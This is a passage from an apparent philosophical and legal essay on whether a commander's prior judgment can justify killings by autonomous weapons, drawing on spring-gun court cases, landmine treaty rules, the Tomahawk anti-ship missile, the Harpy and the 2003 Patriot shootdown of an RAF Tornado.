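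A general judgment can therefore count as a judgment about each person killed, but only if the officer had good grounds at six o'clock to believe that she would be justified in attacking whatever met her description before noon. Whether she had those grounds depends more on the valley than on the weapon. If she had them and the crew were ordinary enemy soldiers on their way to fight, she judged that killing them was permissible, although she never knew they existed. But her reasons for attacking tanks were not reasons for killing a crew that was trying to surrender.

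## Spring guns and mines: force set in advance against whoever comes

A spring gun is a firearm that its owner wires to a door or a trip line, so that an intruder sets it off by coming in. The owner decides in advance to shoot anyone who opens the door, and then goes away. Householders were making general judgments about burglars in this way long before armies could program a computer to look for tanks. After spring guns had injured or killed people, some owners argued that they could lawfully have fired by hand and that the gun had merely fired for them. Courts have ruled on this argument, which is a simple form of the transmission reply.

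### The pistol in the garage

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. He kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage and sometimes slept there. Someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and in May he noticed that the lock on the garage doors was bent. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 calibre pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors and ran a wire to one of them, so that the pistol would fire if that door opened several inches. Two days later, two boys came to the house while he was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. They looked through the windows and saw no one. The older boy, sixteen-year-old Stephen, took off the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door towards him, and the pistol shot him in the face.

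Stephen survived and testified, and a jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. Ceballos appealed, arguing that Stephen was attempting a burglary, that he could lawfully have shot Stephen if he had been at home, and that he had a right to do indirectly what he could have done directly. Courts elsewhere in the United States had recognised an exception of this kind. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to adopt it in criminal cases and upheld the conviction.

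Under the exception, people setting a trap could not know whether it was a crime, because that would depend on who happened to open the door. The judges quoted a commentary on the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws: "liability depends upon fortuitous results". Stephen, for example, said he had come for musical equipment to sell to pay a debt, but that once inside he might not have stolen anything. If the lawfulness of the shot depended on his purpose, it depended on whether a boy Ceballos could not see had decided to steal.

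The judges added that Ceballos would have lost even under the exception. In their view, a burglary justifies deadly force only if it threatens, or reasonably seems to threaten, death or serious injury, and this one threatened nobody because the boys were the only people there. Ceballos had testified that he did not want to come home one night and find a desperate thief inside. That might have been a good reason to shoot a thief who attacked him, but the pistol he had wired to a door went off while he was away, when no thief could attack him.

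Their most general argument was that someone who is present may always realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". A spring gun shoots whoever triggers it, whether that is a burglar, a child or a firefighter.

### The shotgun in the farmhouse

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a civil case, the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to a thief wounded by a spring gun. Edward and Bertha Briney owned a farmhouse that had been unoccupied for ten years. Intruders kept breaking in despite boarded windows and "no trespass" signs. On 11 June 1967 the couple set up a shotgun in a bedroom and wired its trigger to the doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, but Bertha suggested lowering the barrel to hit the legs. Thirty-five days later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and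 the blast tore away much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and then sued the Brineys. One judge dissented, partly because the trial court had not properly asked the jury whether the couple meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten him.

The majority relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. They quoted its rule that landowners cannot do with a mechanical device what they could not do in person. That decided the case, since the Brineys could not have shot a man over fruit jars. Section 85 of the later edition, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, also allows landowners to do with a device whatever they could have done in person, which does not follow from the quoted rule. Ceballos's defence depended on section 85.

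Section 85 has a qualification that matters for the transmission reply. Someone who shoots an intruder by hand can be justified by a reasonable but mistaken belief that he was dangerous. A comment on the section, which the Supreme Court of California quoted, withholds that protection from anyone who uses a deadly device, unless the intruder was in fact dangerous or had come to commit certain serious crimes. The difference makes sense because only someone who has noticed an intruder can have a reasonable belief about him. When the wire pulled the trigger in the farmhouse, neither of the Brineys had any belief about Katko.

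This makes section 85 less helpful to the transmission reply than it looks. Suppose the Brineys had been asleep in the next room when a man came to kill them, and the shotgun hit him as he opened the door. Section 85 would have made the shot lawful, but the gun would also have fired at a lost child. It responded to the door and not to the man's purpose, so it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Section 85 would protect the Brineys because of the intruder's purpose, while the reply needs the Brineys' own reasons to have guided the shot.

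### Inheritance and restraint

The cases leave two principles in conflict. Under what one might call the inheritance principle, a device has its owner's justification whenever it hits someone the owner could lawfully have hit in person. Under the restraint principle, that is not enough, because the owner might have held his fire if he had been there.

Both principles treat the shot as the owner's act, but in *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820) an English judge, Holroyd, reasoned that a trespasser who had been warned fired the gun himself. The trespasser in that case knew there were spring guns in the wood and trod on a wire by accident, and the court would not let him sue. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, reject Holroyd's reasoning, pointing out that the trespasser hopes to miss the wire, just as a man who walks towards an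 armed landowner hopes the landowner will relent, and that neither consents to being shot. The court's decision caused such an outcry that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to do grievous harm, except in a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

American courts have therefore accepted something very like premise 4 of the transmission reply, that the weapon is its user's tool and adds no decision of its own. Ceballos was guilty because the pistol's shot counted as his own act. The premise made him responsible for the shot but did not settle whether it was justified.

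The restraint principle covers two reasons a person at the door might not shoot. He might see a fact that makes shooting wrong, such as that the burglar is an unarmed boy about to run. Or he might pity someone he could lawfully shoot. A better device could detect some of these facts, but it is much less clear that any device could show pity.

Being present does not guarantee restraint either. In an earlier California case, a café owner who suspected a burglary hid inside after dark and shot a burglar without warning, and an appeal court found the killing justifiable. The judges in *Ceballos* distinguished that case partly because someone besides the burglars was on the premises and might have been in danger. But the café owner showed little more discretion than if he had left a spring gun in his place.

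People can also exercise some restraint in advance. Bertha Briney had never seen Katko do anything when she suggested lowering the barrel, but her suggestion may well have saved his life. Her restraint applied to whoever might come. She was several miles away when Katko came, so she could not take into account that he only wanted some jars and spare him for that reason.

### From the garage to the valley

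No writer on military autonomous weapons seems to have applied these cases to them. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz 2019) applies *Katko* to robots that guard property. *Does the right to bear arms cover AI guns and killer robots?* (The Next Web) mentions the American ban on spring guns while discussing a home-made sentry gun. MacIntosh (2017) claims more generally that using a robot is one more way of deputing an agent we do not then directly control, and that law and morality already regulate such relations well. He makes an exception for the technology's limits, which may affect whether it is responsible to depute a robot at all.

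The comparison with war is weakest on necessity. A householder may use deadly force only if he needs it at that moment to prevent death or serious injury. A soldier may usually attack enemy combatants on sight, even when they are asleep or driving away from the front. If the officer had been on the ridge at half past ten and had realised that the tank's crew threatened nobody at that moment, the law of war would still have allowed her to fire. The judges in California were impressed by the possibility that someone present would realise that force was unnecessary, but that realisation would usually make no legal difference to her.

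Her aircraft is also less open to the charge that its results are fortuitous. Opening a door hardly shows that somebody is a murderer, but somebody driving an enemy tank is probably an enemy soldier. If the aircraft recognises tanks reliably, it is not luck that most of the people it kills are people she was permitted to kill.

Some of the courts' reasoning still applies, because certain facts, such as a surrender or civilians beside the tank, also remove a soldier's permission to kill, and a person on the ridge might notice them when the aircraft did not. In the valley the restraint principle applies only to these exceptions, whereas in the garage it applied to the whole question of whether force was needed. How much it matters depends on how often the exceptions occur and how many of them the weapon can detect. Pity is still relevant too, but only morally. The officer was permitted to kill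 the crew but not obliged to, and by sending the aircraft she gave up the chance to let them go.

The principle of judging the owner by his conduct when he sets the trap also carries over to autonomous weapons. Iowa later went further than *Katko*. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap for people if it can cause serious injury, with no exception for traps that hit a dangerous intruder. An army need not accept a ban that complete, but it can judge its officers by the same principle. Whether the officer was right to launch depends on what she had reason to expect at six o'clock. If the launch was reckless, it would be no defence that only enemy soldiers came along.

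According to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, South Korea and Israel have deployed sentry guns that select targets and alert a human operator, who decides whether to fire. Unlike Ceballos, the operator can decline to shoot someone like the boy at the door.

### How long a mine may stay active

A mine is a closer military parallel to the spring gun. Unlike a mortar shell, it may go off months or years after someone decided to lay it. Sparrow uses mines to argue that a soldier can intend to kill whoever triggers a weapon. In the preamble to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, reprinted in *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, the parties describe these mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and having severe consequences "for years after emplacement".

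A separate treaty, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), restricts mines without banning them all. Usually called Amended Protocol II, it belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has been in force since 3 December 1998, and the United Nations' page on *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, listed 106 parties in July 2025. The protocol defines indiscriminate use as a kind of placement. For example, an army breaks the rule if it places mines where it should expect them to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, regardless of who later steps on them. So the protocol, like the Iowa statute, regulates the general decision that people make beforehand.

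The strictest time limits apply to anti-personnel mines that an army delivers remotely, whether by artillery, missile, rocket or mortar or by dropping them from aircraft. Each mine must have a mechanism that destroys it and a back-up that makes it permanently inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

| Time after emplacement | Design standard |
|---|---|
| 30 days | No more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct |
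| 120 days | No more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still function, counting both mechanisms |

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 should remain after thirty days and at most ten should still work after 120 days. If a full tenth never self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 99 per cent of those, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked area. Soldiers must monitor that area, keep civilians out with fences or other means, and normally clear the mines before abandoning it. The protocol also allows mines that throw fragments in one direction to be left unfenced for up to 72 hours, if they are close to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area.

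A fence makes the general judgment behind a mine more accurate without changing the mine. "Anyone who treads here is an enemy soldier" is a bad description of the people who cross an open field, but it becomes much more accurate once the army has kept everyone else out. The English exception for houses at night worked in a similar way, since someone who breaks into a house after dark is more likely to endanger people than someone who wanders through a wood.

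Booby traps can select their victims on a worse basis. The protocol forbids attaching them to, among other things, wounded or dead people, medical supplies and children's toys. A trap on a wounded man is most likely to kill somebody who has stopped to help him, and stopping to help is close to the opposite of a reason for being killed.

A timer on a mine limits how long the army relies on its description of who will come, but doesn't make that description more accurate. Suppose fifty enemy soldiers cross a mined field every day for five days, until the front moves away, and two farmers cross it every day throughout. In the first five days, someone crossing the field is twenty-five times as likely to be a soldier as a farmer. From the sixth day, only the farmers cross, but most of the mines may remain active until the thirtieth. A five-day timer would have been far better, but to choose it,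 the officer would have had to predict when the front would move.

For other remotely delivered mines, such as those meant for vehicles, the protocol refers more directly to the user's purpose. As far as feasible, their back-up must be designed to stop them working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which the army placed them. This nearly requires the mine to track its user's reason. In practice, a battery runs down at the same rate whether the army still needs the road or gave it up on the second day, so the time limit is a proxy for the purpose. Current proposals to limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate use the same proxy.

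### A mine that can tell soldiers from civilians

A mine might have a sensor that checks who is coming, either instead of a clock or in addition to one. Purves and colleagues deny in a footnote that their argument obliges armies to keep using simple mines instead, but they maintain that the right-reasons objection applies only to the discriminating mine, because only it would choose whom to kill.

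Suppose a simple mine explodes under anybody's foot, and an improved version has a sensor that blocks the explosion when it detects a civilian. The sensor can only prevent explosions, so everyone the improved mine kills would also have been killed by the simple one. It is hard to see what new complaint a soldier could have about the improved mine on his own behalf.

That argument is not conclusive, because sparing some people can wrong the rest. Suppose the sensor blocks the explosion for everyone except members of an ethnic group that the army hates. This mine, too, kills only people who would have died on the simple one, but the army's reason for fitting the sensor makes it plainly worse in one respect. If hatred can be transmitted to a victim through a sensor, a decision to kill only people who are liable to attack should be able to be transmitted too. The case that best supports the footnote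 therefore also supports the transmission reply.

Purves and colleagues could answer that the army chooses in the racist case, whereas the discriminating mine chooses for itself. They would then have to explain what turns a sensor's output into a choice. An anti-tank mine that a person's weight cannot set off is selective, but nobody thinks it chooses tanks or is morally worse in any respect than a mine that kills whoever steps on it. If selectivity were enough for choice, fitting a stiffer spring would create a moral objection. If choice requires more than selectivity, a mine with a simple filter does not choose, and the objection does not apply to it.

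The objection is more plausible for the weapons that Purves and colleagues mainly have in mind, whose decisions even their makers might not understand. But the problem there, as with any weapon that relies on a trained network, is that nobody may know the grounds on which the weapon discriminates. A mine that discriminated on known and acceptable grounds would still carry out its user's judgment better than one that did not discriminate at all.

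Even a mine with a perfect sensor of this kind could kill someone after the reason for laying it had lapsed. Suppose the war ends on the tenth day, and on the twelfth a uniformed soldier crosses the field on his way home. The sensor correctly identifies him as not a civilian, and the mine explodes. Whoever laid it had a reason to kill advancing soldiers, but that reason lapsed when the war ended.

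## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and the Harpy: distance between decision and strike

A mine stays in place, so its user knows where it will kill, but not whom. With the Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM), which the US Navy had in the 1980s, the user might not know even the location. A captain could fire it at a Soviet ship far beyond the horizon. If the ship had moved by the time the missile arrived, the missile flew a search pattern until its sensors detected a ship, and then attacked. Nobody could redirect or recall it after launch.

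According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the TASM was the first fully autonomous weapon in operational service, although nobody recognised this at the time. The Navy never fired it in combat. The evidence about it comes from simulations, an official review and an officer who trained on it.

### A weapon that officers did not want to fire

The Navy's existing anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, reached only about 60 nautical miles. To hit Soviet ships farther away, engineers fitted the new Tomahawk cruise missile with a 1,000-pound conventional warhead and a guidance system derived from the Harpoon's. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing, says that the missile could fly 450 nautical miles, but that having to search for a target reduced its effective range to about 250. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Weapon Choice* says that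 it entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983.

No ship's own sensors could identify another ship 250 miles away, so the Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders. Between reports, it projected each ship's position from its estimated course and speed. This information was usually less than an hour old when it reached the firing ship. Planners then chose the flight path that gave the missile the best chance of finding its target rather than a merchant ship. The missile also had a receiver that could detect the target's radar, but only when that radar was on. The Soviet navy solved the problem of locating the target by having aircraft follow it and send corrections to missiles in flight, but American submarines relied on stealth, and their doctrine ruled this out.

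Before a production decision due in December 1981, auditors working for the US Congress judged in GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* that the Navy's ability to find and target ships over the horizon was seriously limited, and its ability to identify them especially weak. A simulation later in the decade supported their judgment. According to Naval Gazing, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, when the Navy had wanted 90 per cent to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ones, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

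Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The longer the missile was in the air, the larger the area where the target might be. The missile could search that area, but it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel, so a wider search made it more likely to hit the wrong ship. McGrath thought this risk might be acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but that a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire in any lesser conflict. He also worried about wasting an expensive missile on an empty stretch of sea.

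The Navy retired the TASM in 1994. Naval Gazing links this to the end of the Cold War, after which the Navy quickly converted the missiles to attack land targets. McGrath's account is one officer's recollection, not an official reason, but it may explain why the Navy gave up the missile so readily.

### Hitting the wrong enemy ship

A captain who fired a TASM had usually made a judgment about a particular ship, unlike the officer who sent her aircraft into the valley. But the missile could not track the ship while it was beyond the range of the missile's sensors. By the time the missile began to search, the captain's judgment had in practice become a rule for attacking something like that ship, somewhere near where it had been.

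This makes the 53 hits on other enemy ships hard to classify. Suppose the captain chose a cruiser because it was about to fire on a convoy, and his missile sank a supply ship fifteen miles away. The law of war would probably have allowed an attack on the supply ship. But the captain had not considered attacking it, and his reason for attacking the cruiser was no reason to kill the supply ship's crew. If he had decided beforehand that any Soviet naval vessel in that area was worth sinking, the same hit would have carried out his decision.

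A captain could not satisfy the transmission reply just by making his judgments vaguer, because, like the officer in the valley, he would then need good grounds for attacking every ship that fitted his description. Captains firing the TASM often lacked good information about even one ship.

### Waiting for a radar to switch on

The user of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, does not need to know of any target. The Harpy is in effect a slow cruise missile that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into a radar when it detects one that meets its criteria. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China, India and South Korea. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) calculate that it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, based on its range of 500 kilometres and top speed of 185 kilometres an hour.

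Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile homes in on radars. The HARM flies about 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. That is too short to wait for a radar to appear, so a pilot has to fire it at one she already knows about. The two weapons differ mainly in how long they fly and how much ground they cover. The Harpy's sensor and software need not be any better than the HARM's, so Scharre concludes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon".

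The Harpy suits the transmission reply well in one respect. An air-defence radar that switches on in wartime is usually helping somebody to shoot down aircraft, so the signal it emits is closely connected with the reason for attacking. But the signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that radar-homing missiles in general have this limitation, since the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital. A pilot with a HARM can at least ask what is next to the radar before she fires, but someone launching a Harpy may be unable to, because the enemy may not yet have parked the radar that it will hit.

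A cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates leaves much less undecided at launch, although it may fly farther and for longer. The land-attack Tomahawk is the best-known example. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired* cites a Washington Post report that the US Navy fired more than 850 of them in the first four weeks of the 2026 campaign. Scharre and Horowitz note that a cruise missile's flight can last several hours, so the people who launched it may have no live view of the target just before it hits. They have to decide based on what the target is and how likely civilians are to be near that location, but they can expect a building to be in the same place when the missile arrives.

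### Metres, minutes and situations

People who say that such weapons put distance between a decision and a death may mean the metres between the launcher and the target, the minutes between the decision and the strike, or the range of situations the weapon may encounter before it strikes. Each of these can vary independently of the others.

| Weapon | Launcher to target | Decision to strike | What the weapon may meet |
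|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 90 km | About 4.5 minutes | One known radar |
| TASM | Up to about 460 km | Half an hour or more | One known ship, wherever it has gone, and any other ship nearby |
| Harpy | Up to 500 km | Up to 2.7 hours | Any radar that switches on in the area |
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | Hundreds of km | Up to several hours | One known place and whoever is there |
| Anti-personnel mine | None | Days to years | Whoever treads on it |

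Distance alone does not weaken a human judgment. The US Army designed one missile to carry six smaller anti-tank weapons up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that people had already selected, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. Each small weapon picked out its own vehicle, but people had decided to attack every vehicle in the group. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters forty anti-tank charges from an aircraft, searches only a few acres for a few seconds, so a pilot who drops one has to know that there are tanks underneath.

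A weapon can also go badly wrong while it is still near the people who fired it. In the Second World War, German submarines fired a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Scharre reports that two of the submarines, U-972 and U-377, sank soon after firing, when their torpedoes circled back towards the submarines' own propellers. The crews had judged that the torpedo should sink whatever was making a noise in front of them, but its criterion covered noise from any direction. The Germans responded by keeping the homing device off for the first 400 metres, and crews began to dive and go silent immediately after firing.

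Let *J* be the set of situations in which the person's reasons would justify the attack, and let *W* be the set of situations the weapon may meet in which it would attack. If *W* lies within *J*, the person's judgment covers whatever the weapon does. If part of *W* lies outside *J*, what matters is how likely the weapon is to meet a situation in that part.

Neither set includes physical distance, which matters indirectly. A missile takes longer to reach a more distant target, and a captain who cannot see over the horizon has to rely on what others tell him. Not seeing the target makes his judgment worse when he forms it, but a good report from a helicopter crew can correct that. Distance alone causes no further problems.

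Minutes matter more, because most things in war change with time and *W* usually grows, though at very different rates. If only soldiers use a bridge on a closed road, a decision to destroy it may stay sound for hours, while a decision to attack a ship in a busy strait may not stay sound for ten minutes. Delay also creates a separate problem, because the captain may change his mind even if nothing at sea has changed. That is a loss of control, but it does not show that the reasons he had when he fired fail to apply to the target.

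The distance that weakens a prior judgment is therefore the variety of situations it has to cover. The Harpy is the clearest case. Even if it flew at the same speed as the HARM and hit targets at the same range, it would be more open-ended, because its user decides about radars that she does not know exist.

### A ship at thirty knots

A simple calculation shows how quickly the range of situations can widen. It rests on the following assumptions about a hypothetical missile that can fly about as far as the TASM.

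- The missile flies 250 nautical miles in a straight line at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour).
- The captain knows exactly where the target is when he fires.
- The target may then take any course at up to 30 knots.
- Neutral ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles.

The flight takes 250 ÷ 480 hours, or about 31 minutes. In that time the target can travel about 15.6 nautical miles in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 767 square nautical miles (π × 15.6²). On average, the circle contains 0.767 neutral ships. If the ships are scattered at random, the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.767), or about 46 per cent, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 54 per cent.

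If the captain fires from 50 miles, which is within the Harpoon's range, the flight takes just over six minutes. The circle shrinks to about 31 square miles, and the chance that it contains a neutral ship falls to about 3 per cent. Firing from a fifth of the distance makes the area twenty-five times smaller because the radius is proportional to the flight time and the area is proportional to the square of the radius.

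The second assumption is generous, because the real Navy's information was often some minutes old and occasionally more than an hour old. The target could have been moving since someone last saw it, before the captain fired.

| Launch distance | Age of the sighting at launch | Area where the target may be | Chance of at least one neutral ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nautical miles | None | 31 square miles | 3% |
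| 250 nautical miles | None | 767 square miles | 54% |
| 50 nautical miles | One hour | 3,447 square miles | 97% |
| 250 nautical miles | One hour | 6,540 square miles | More than 99% |

A captain 50 miles away with an hour-old report is therefore in a worse position than one 250 miles away with a fresh report, which is another reason not to treat physical distance as the problem.

The missile will attack a neutral ship in the circle only if it finds that ship before the target and fails to recognise it as neutral. Suppose that the missile searches the whole circle and attacks the first ship it meets because it cannot tell ships apart, and that each ship present is equally likely to be first. The chance that it attacks a neutral ship is then about 30 per cent from 250 miles and about 1.5 per cent from 50. If its sensors correctly reject nine neutral ships in ten, the chance from 250 miles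 falls to about 4 per cent. A better sensor can therefore make up for a long flight by reducing the number of situations in which the weapon would attack.

These figures depend heavily on traffic. Ships keep to shipping lanes, so some waters have far fewer than one ship per 1,000 square miles and others have far more. Real warships also rarely run at full speed in an unpredictable direction. The calculation supports McGrath's complaint about the growing area of uncertainty, but it does not predict how the TASM would have performed.

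Updates sent during the flight can also shrink the circle. McGrath told Scharre that he would most want a datalink in a future missile, so that the ship could update it on the target. Later Tomahawks have one. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes a January 2015 test in which a destroyer fired a Tomahawk on a planned route, a surveillance aircraft sent the target's position to a control centre in California, and the centre updated the missile before it hit a moving ship. The latest version, Block V, adds the ability to strike moving ships, according to Army Recognition's *Operation Epic Fury highlights U.S. Navy Tomahawk missile strikes in combat operations*.

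In the imaginary case, an exact update five minutes before impact would reduce the circle to about 20 square miles and the chance of a neutral ship in it to about 2 per cent, whatever the launch distance. A datalink also lets people call off the attack. But an enemy can jam it, which is one reason armies want weapons that work without one.

### Keeping everyone else out

A navy could also deal with neutral ships by making sure that none are in the area. If the circle can contain only enemy warships, its size hardly matters. *W* still grows with every minute of the flight, but it stays inside *J*. This is the best argument that a judgment can survive a long delay, and it underlies Sparrow's suggestion about fighting confined to a distinct area, or "kill box". He expects military equipment to be easy to recognise in air combat and in attacks on air defences, and is a little less confident about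 surface ships.

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, published in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, Maciek Zając (2024) extends the argument to hypothetical uncrewed fighters that attack enemy aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic, where every aircraft is military. He claims that the crew of a modern warplane can leave the fight only by bailing out, especially when the opposing aircraft are too far apart to see each other, so he thinks everyone aboard an enemy aircraft in the zone is a legitimate target until they bail out. He concedes that the weapon's attacks would probably be wrong if a commander used it elsewhere or if it malfunctioned and left the zone, but he says this is true of any weapon used inappropriately.

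Zając is answering the claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law of war, so he needs only one counterexample. He does not claim that the weapon transmits anybody's reasons, but his example supports the transmission reply well. The commander's reason for shooting down an aircraft is that it is an enemy warplane. The uncrewed fighter may respond only to the fact that the aircraft is inside the zone and is not on its own side. As long as the zone stays closed, any aircraft that meets this description is an enemy warplane. A fence around a minefield makes a crude sensor accurate in the same way.

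Surrender is the first difficulty. In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying his MiG-25 to Japan. That was in peacetime, but a pilot might try the same in a war. He could enter the zone and radio that he wanted to land, and if he were believed, it would be wrong to shoot him down. A pilot can therefore leave a fight without bailing out, though Zając is right that surrender in the air is rare and difficult. A human pilot firing from beyond visual range would not notice a surrender either unless someone told her. Planners who foresee this can name a radio frequency and a course for anyone who wants to surrender, and program the fighters to spare aircraft that follow that course.

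Surrender is easier to perform at sea, which makes it harder to dismiss. A ship can stop, signal and wait, and a boarding party from the attacking captain's navy may already be on deck. Sparrow mentions a "surrender beacon", a device that would tell autonomous weapons that its owner had stopped fighting, and thinks it more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. The beacon would have to survive whatever made the crew surrender, and the enemy would have to refrain from switching it on while still fighting.

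Damage is a more serious problem, because closing an area does nothing about it. Sparrow's badly damaged warship was a legitimate target when it entered the area. An attack can also cause such damage itself. GAO expected the Navy to fire its long-range missiles in salvoes. Suppose the first missile sets the target on fire, the crew begin to abandon ship, and a second missile arrives two minutes later. The captain who fired them had reason to launch two, since either might have missed. But once the first had worked, his judgment was out of date, and he had no reason to kill the sailors in the boats.

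In the air, Zając can reply that a damaged warplane with a crew aboard is usually still a lawful target. There are exceptions, such as a crew who have lost consciousness because their oxygen has failed, but an opponent many miles away would not know about that. A stronger objection is that a zone containing only military aircraft may still contain people who are not combatants. A military transport may be carrying wounded soldiers, evacuated civilians or prisoners of war, and the prisoners might even be from the side that launched the fighters. So it is not true by definition that nobody in the zone can be wronged. Planners could reduce the risk by restricting the fighters to targets with the radar signature of a fighter or bomber, but they would then be relying on recognition again and not only on the closure.

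Closing an area does not guarantee that only enemy targets will be inside it. Sparrow observes that foreign warships may be passing through the enemy's territorial waters and that neutral troops or peacekeepers may be near legitimate targets. Airspace is easier to control than the sea, but the control is still imperfect. Scharre recalls that in 1983 the Soviets shot down an airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. The case shows how dangerous it is to infer what an aircraft is from where it is. It does not show that people are safer than machines, because a human pilot fired the missiles.

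A closure that doesn't keep out every neutral ship also becomes less useful the longer the weapon is in the air. Suppose a warning keeps nineteen out of twenty neutral ships away from the area in the earlier calculation, which leaves one per 20,000 square miles. For a 31-minute flight, the warning lowers the chance of a neutral ship being in the circle from 54 per cent to about 4. But if the missile could wait for two and a half hours, as a Harpy can, the target could be anywhere in about 17,700 square miles, and the chance would rise to about 59 per cent. A navy that closes an area therefore has to keep watching it for as long as its weapons are in the air, and the quality of the captain's judgment will depend on how well it does so.

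## Patriot in 2003 and drones in Ukraine: target criteria fixed by designers

Crude target criteria are accurate in a closed area as long as only the enemy is inside it. But in March 2003, almost everything flying over Kuwait belonged to the coalition that had just invaded Iraq, which controlled the airspace. Batteries of Patriot, an American missile system whose computer classifies whatever its radar detects, were deployed there. Just before midnight on 22 March, British time, one of them shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator.

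### The Tornado that met every criterion

The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, which home in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings, including the sequence of events.

1. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. At about 18,000 feet it began to descend.
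2. Its flight path now matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an IFF signal ("identification friend or foe"), a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, which was itself one of the marks of a hostile missile.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

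The programmers based the criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so the criteria were "very broad". The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's groundcrew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF if they had known that theirs had failed.

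The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had to reach its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the training of Patriot crews, the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft and misleading instructions to aircrew. The broad criteria were therefore only part of the cause, but they explain why the system classified a descending aircraft that gave no reply as a missile.

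### Whose judgment governed the launch

The crew decided to launch that night, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Formally, this met the demand of many critics of autonomous weapons that a person make a particular judgment about a particular object. But the computers supplied almost all the content of that judgment. MIT Technology Review describes a control station where the crew see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator with no other information adds no evidence by agreeing with an icon.

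The crew's training discouraged them from looking further. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

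The crew resemble the clerks in Robillard's office building, except that nobody had deceived the crew. They knew they were about to destroy something and could have held their fire. They fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them, which would have justified firing if it had been true. The right-reasons objection, which concerns killings that no one's reasons govern, therefore barely applies to this launch, even though it killed two allies. The objection applies fully in the valley case, where the officer's aircraft killed three enemy soldiers she was permitted to kill. People who want a human to decide on each strike should therefore require more than that the human act for a reason.

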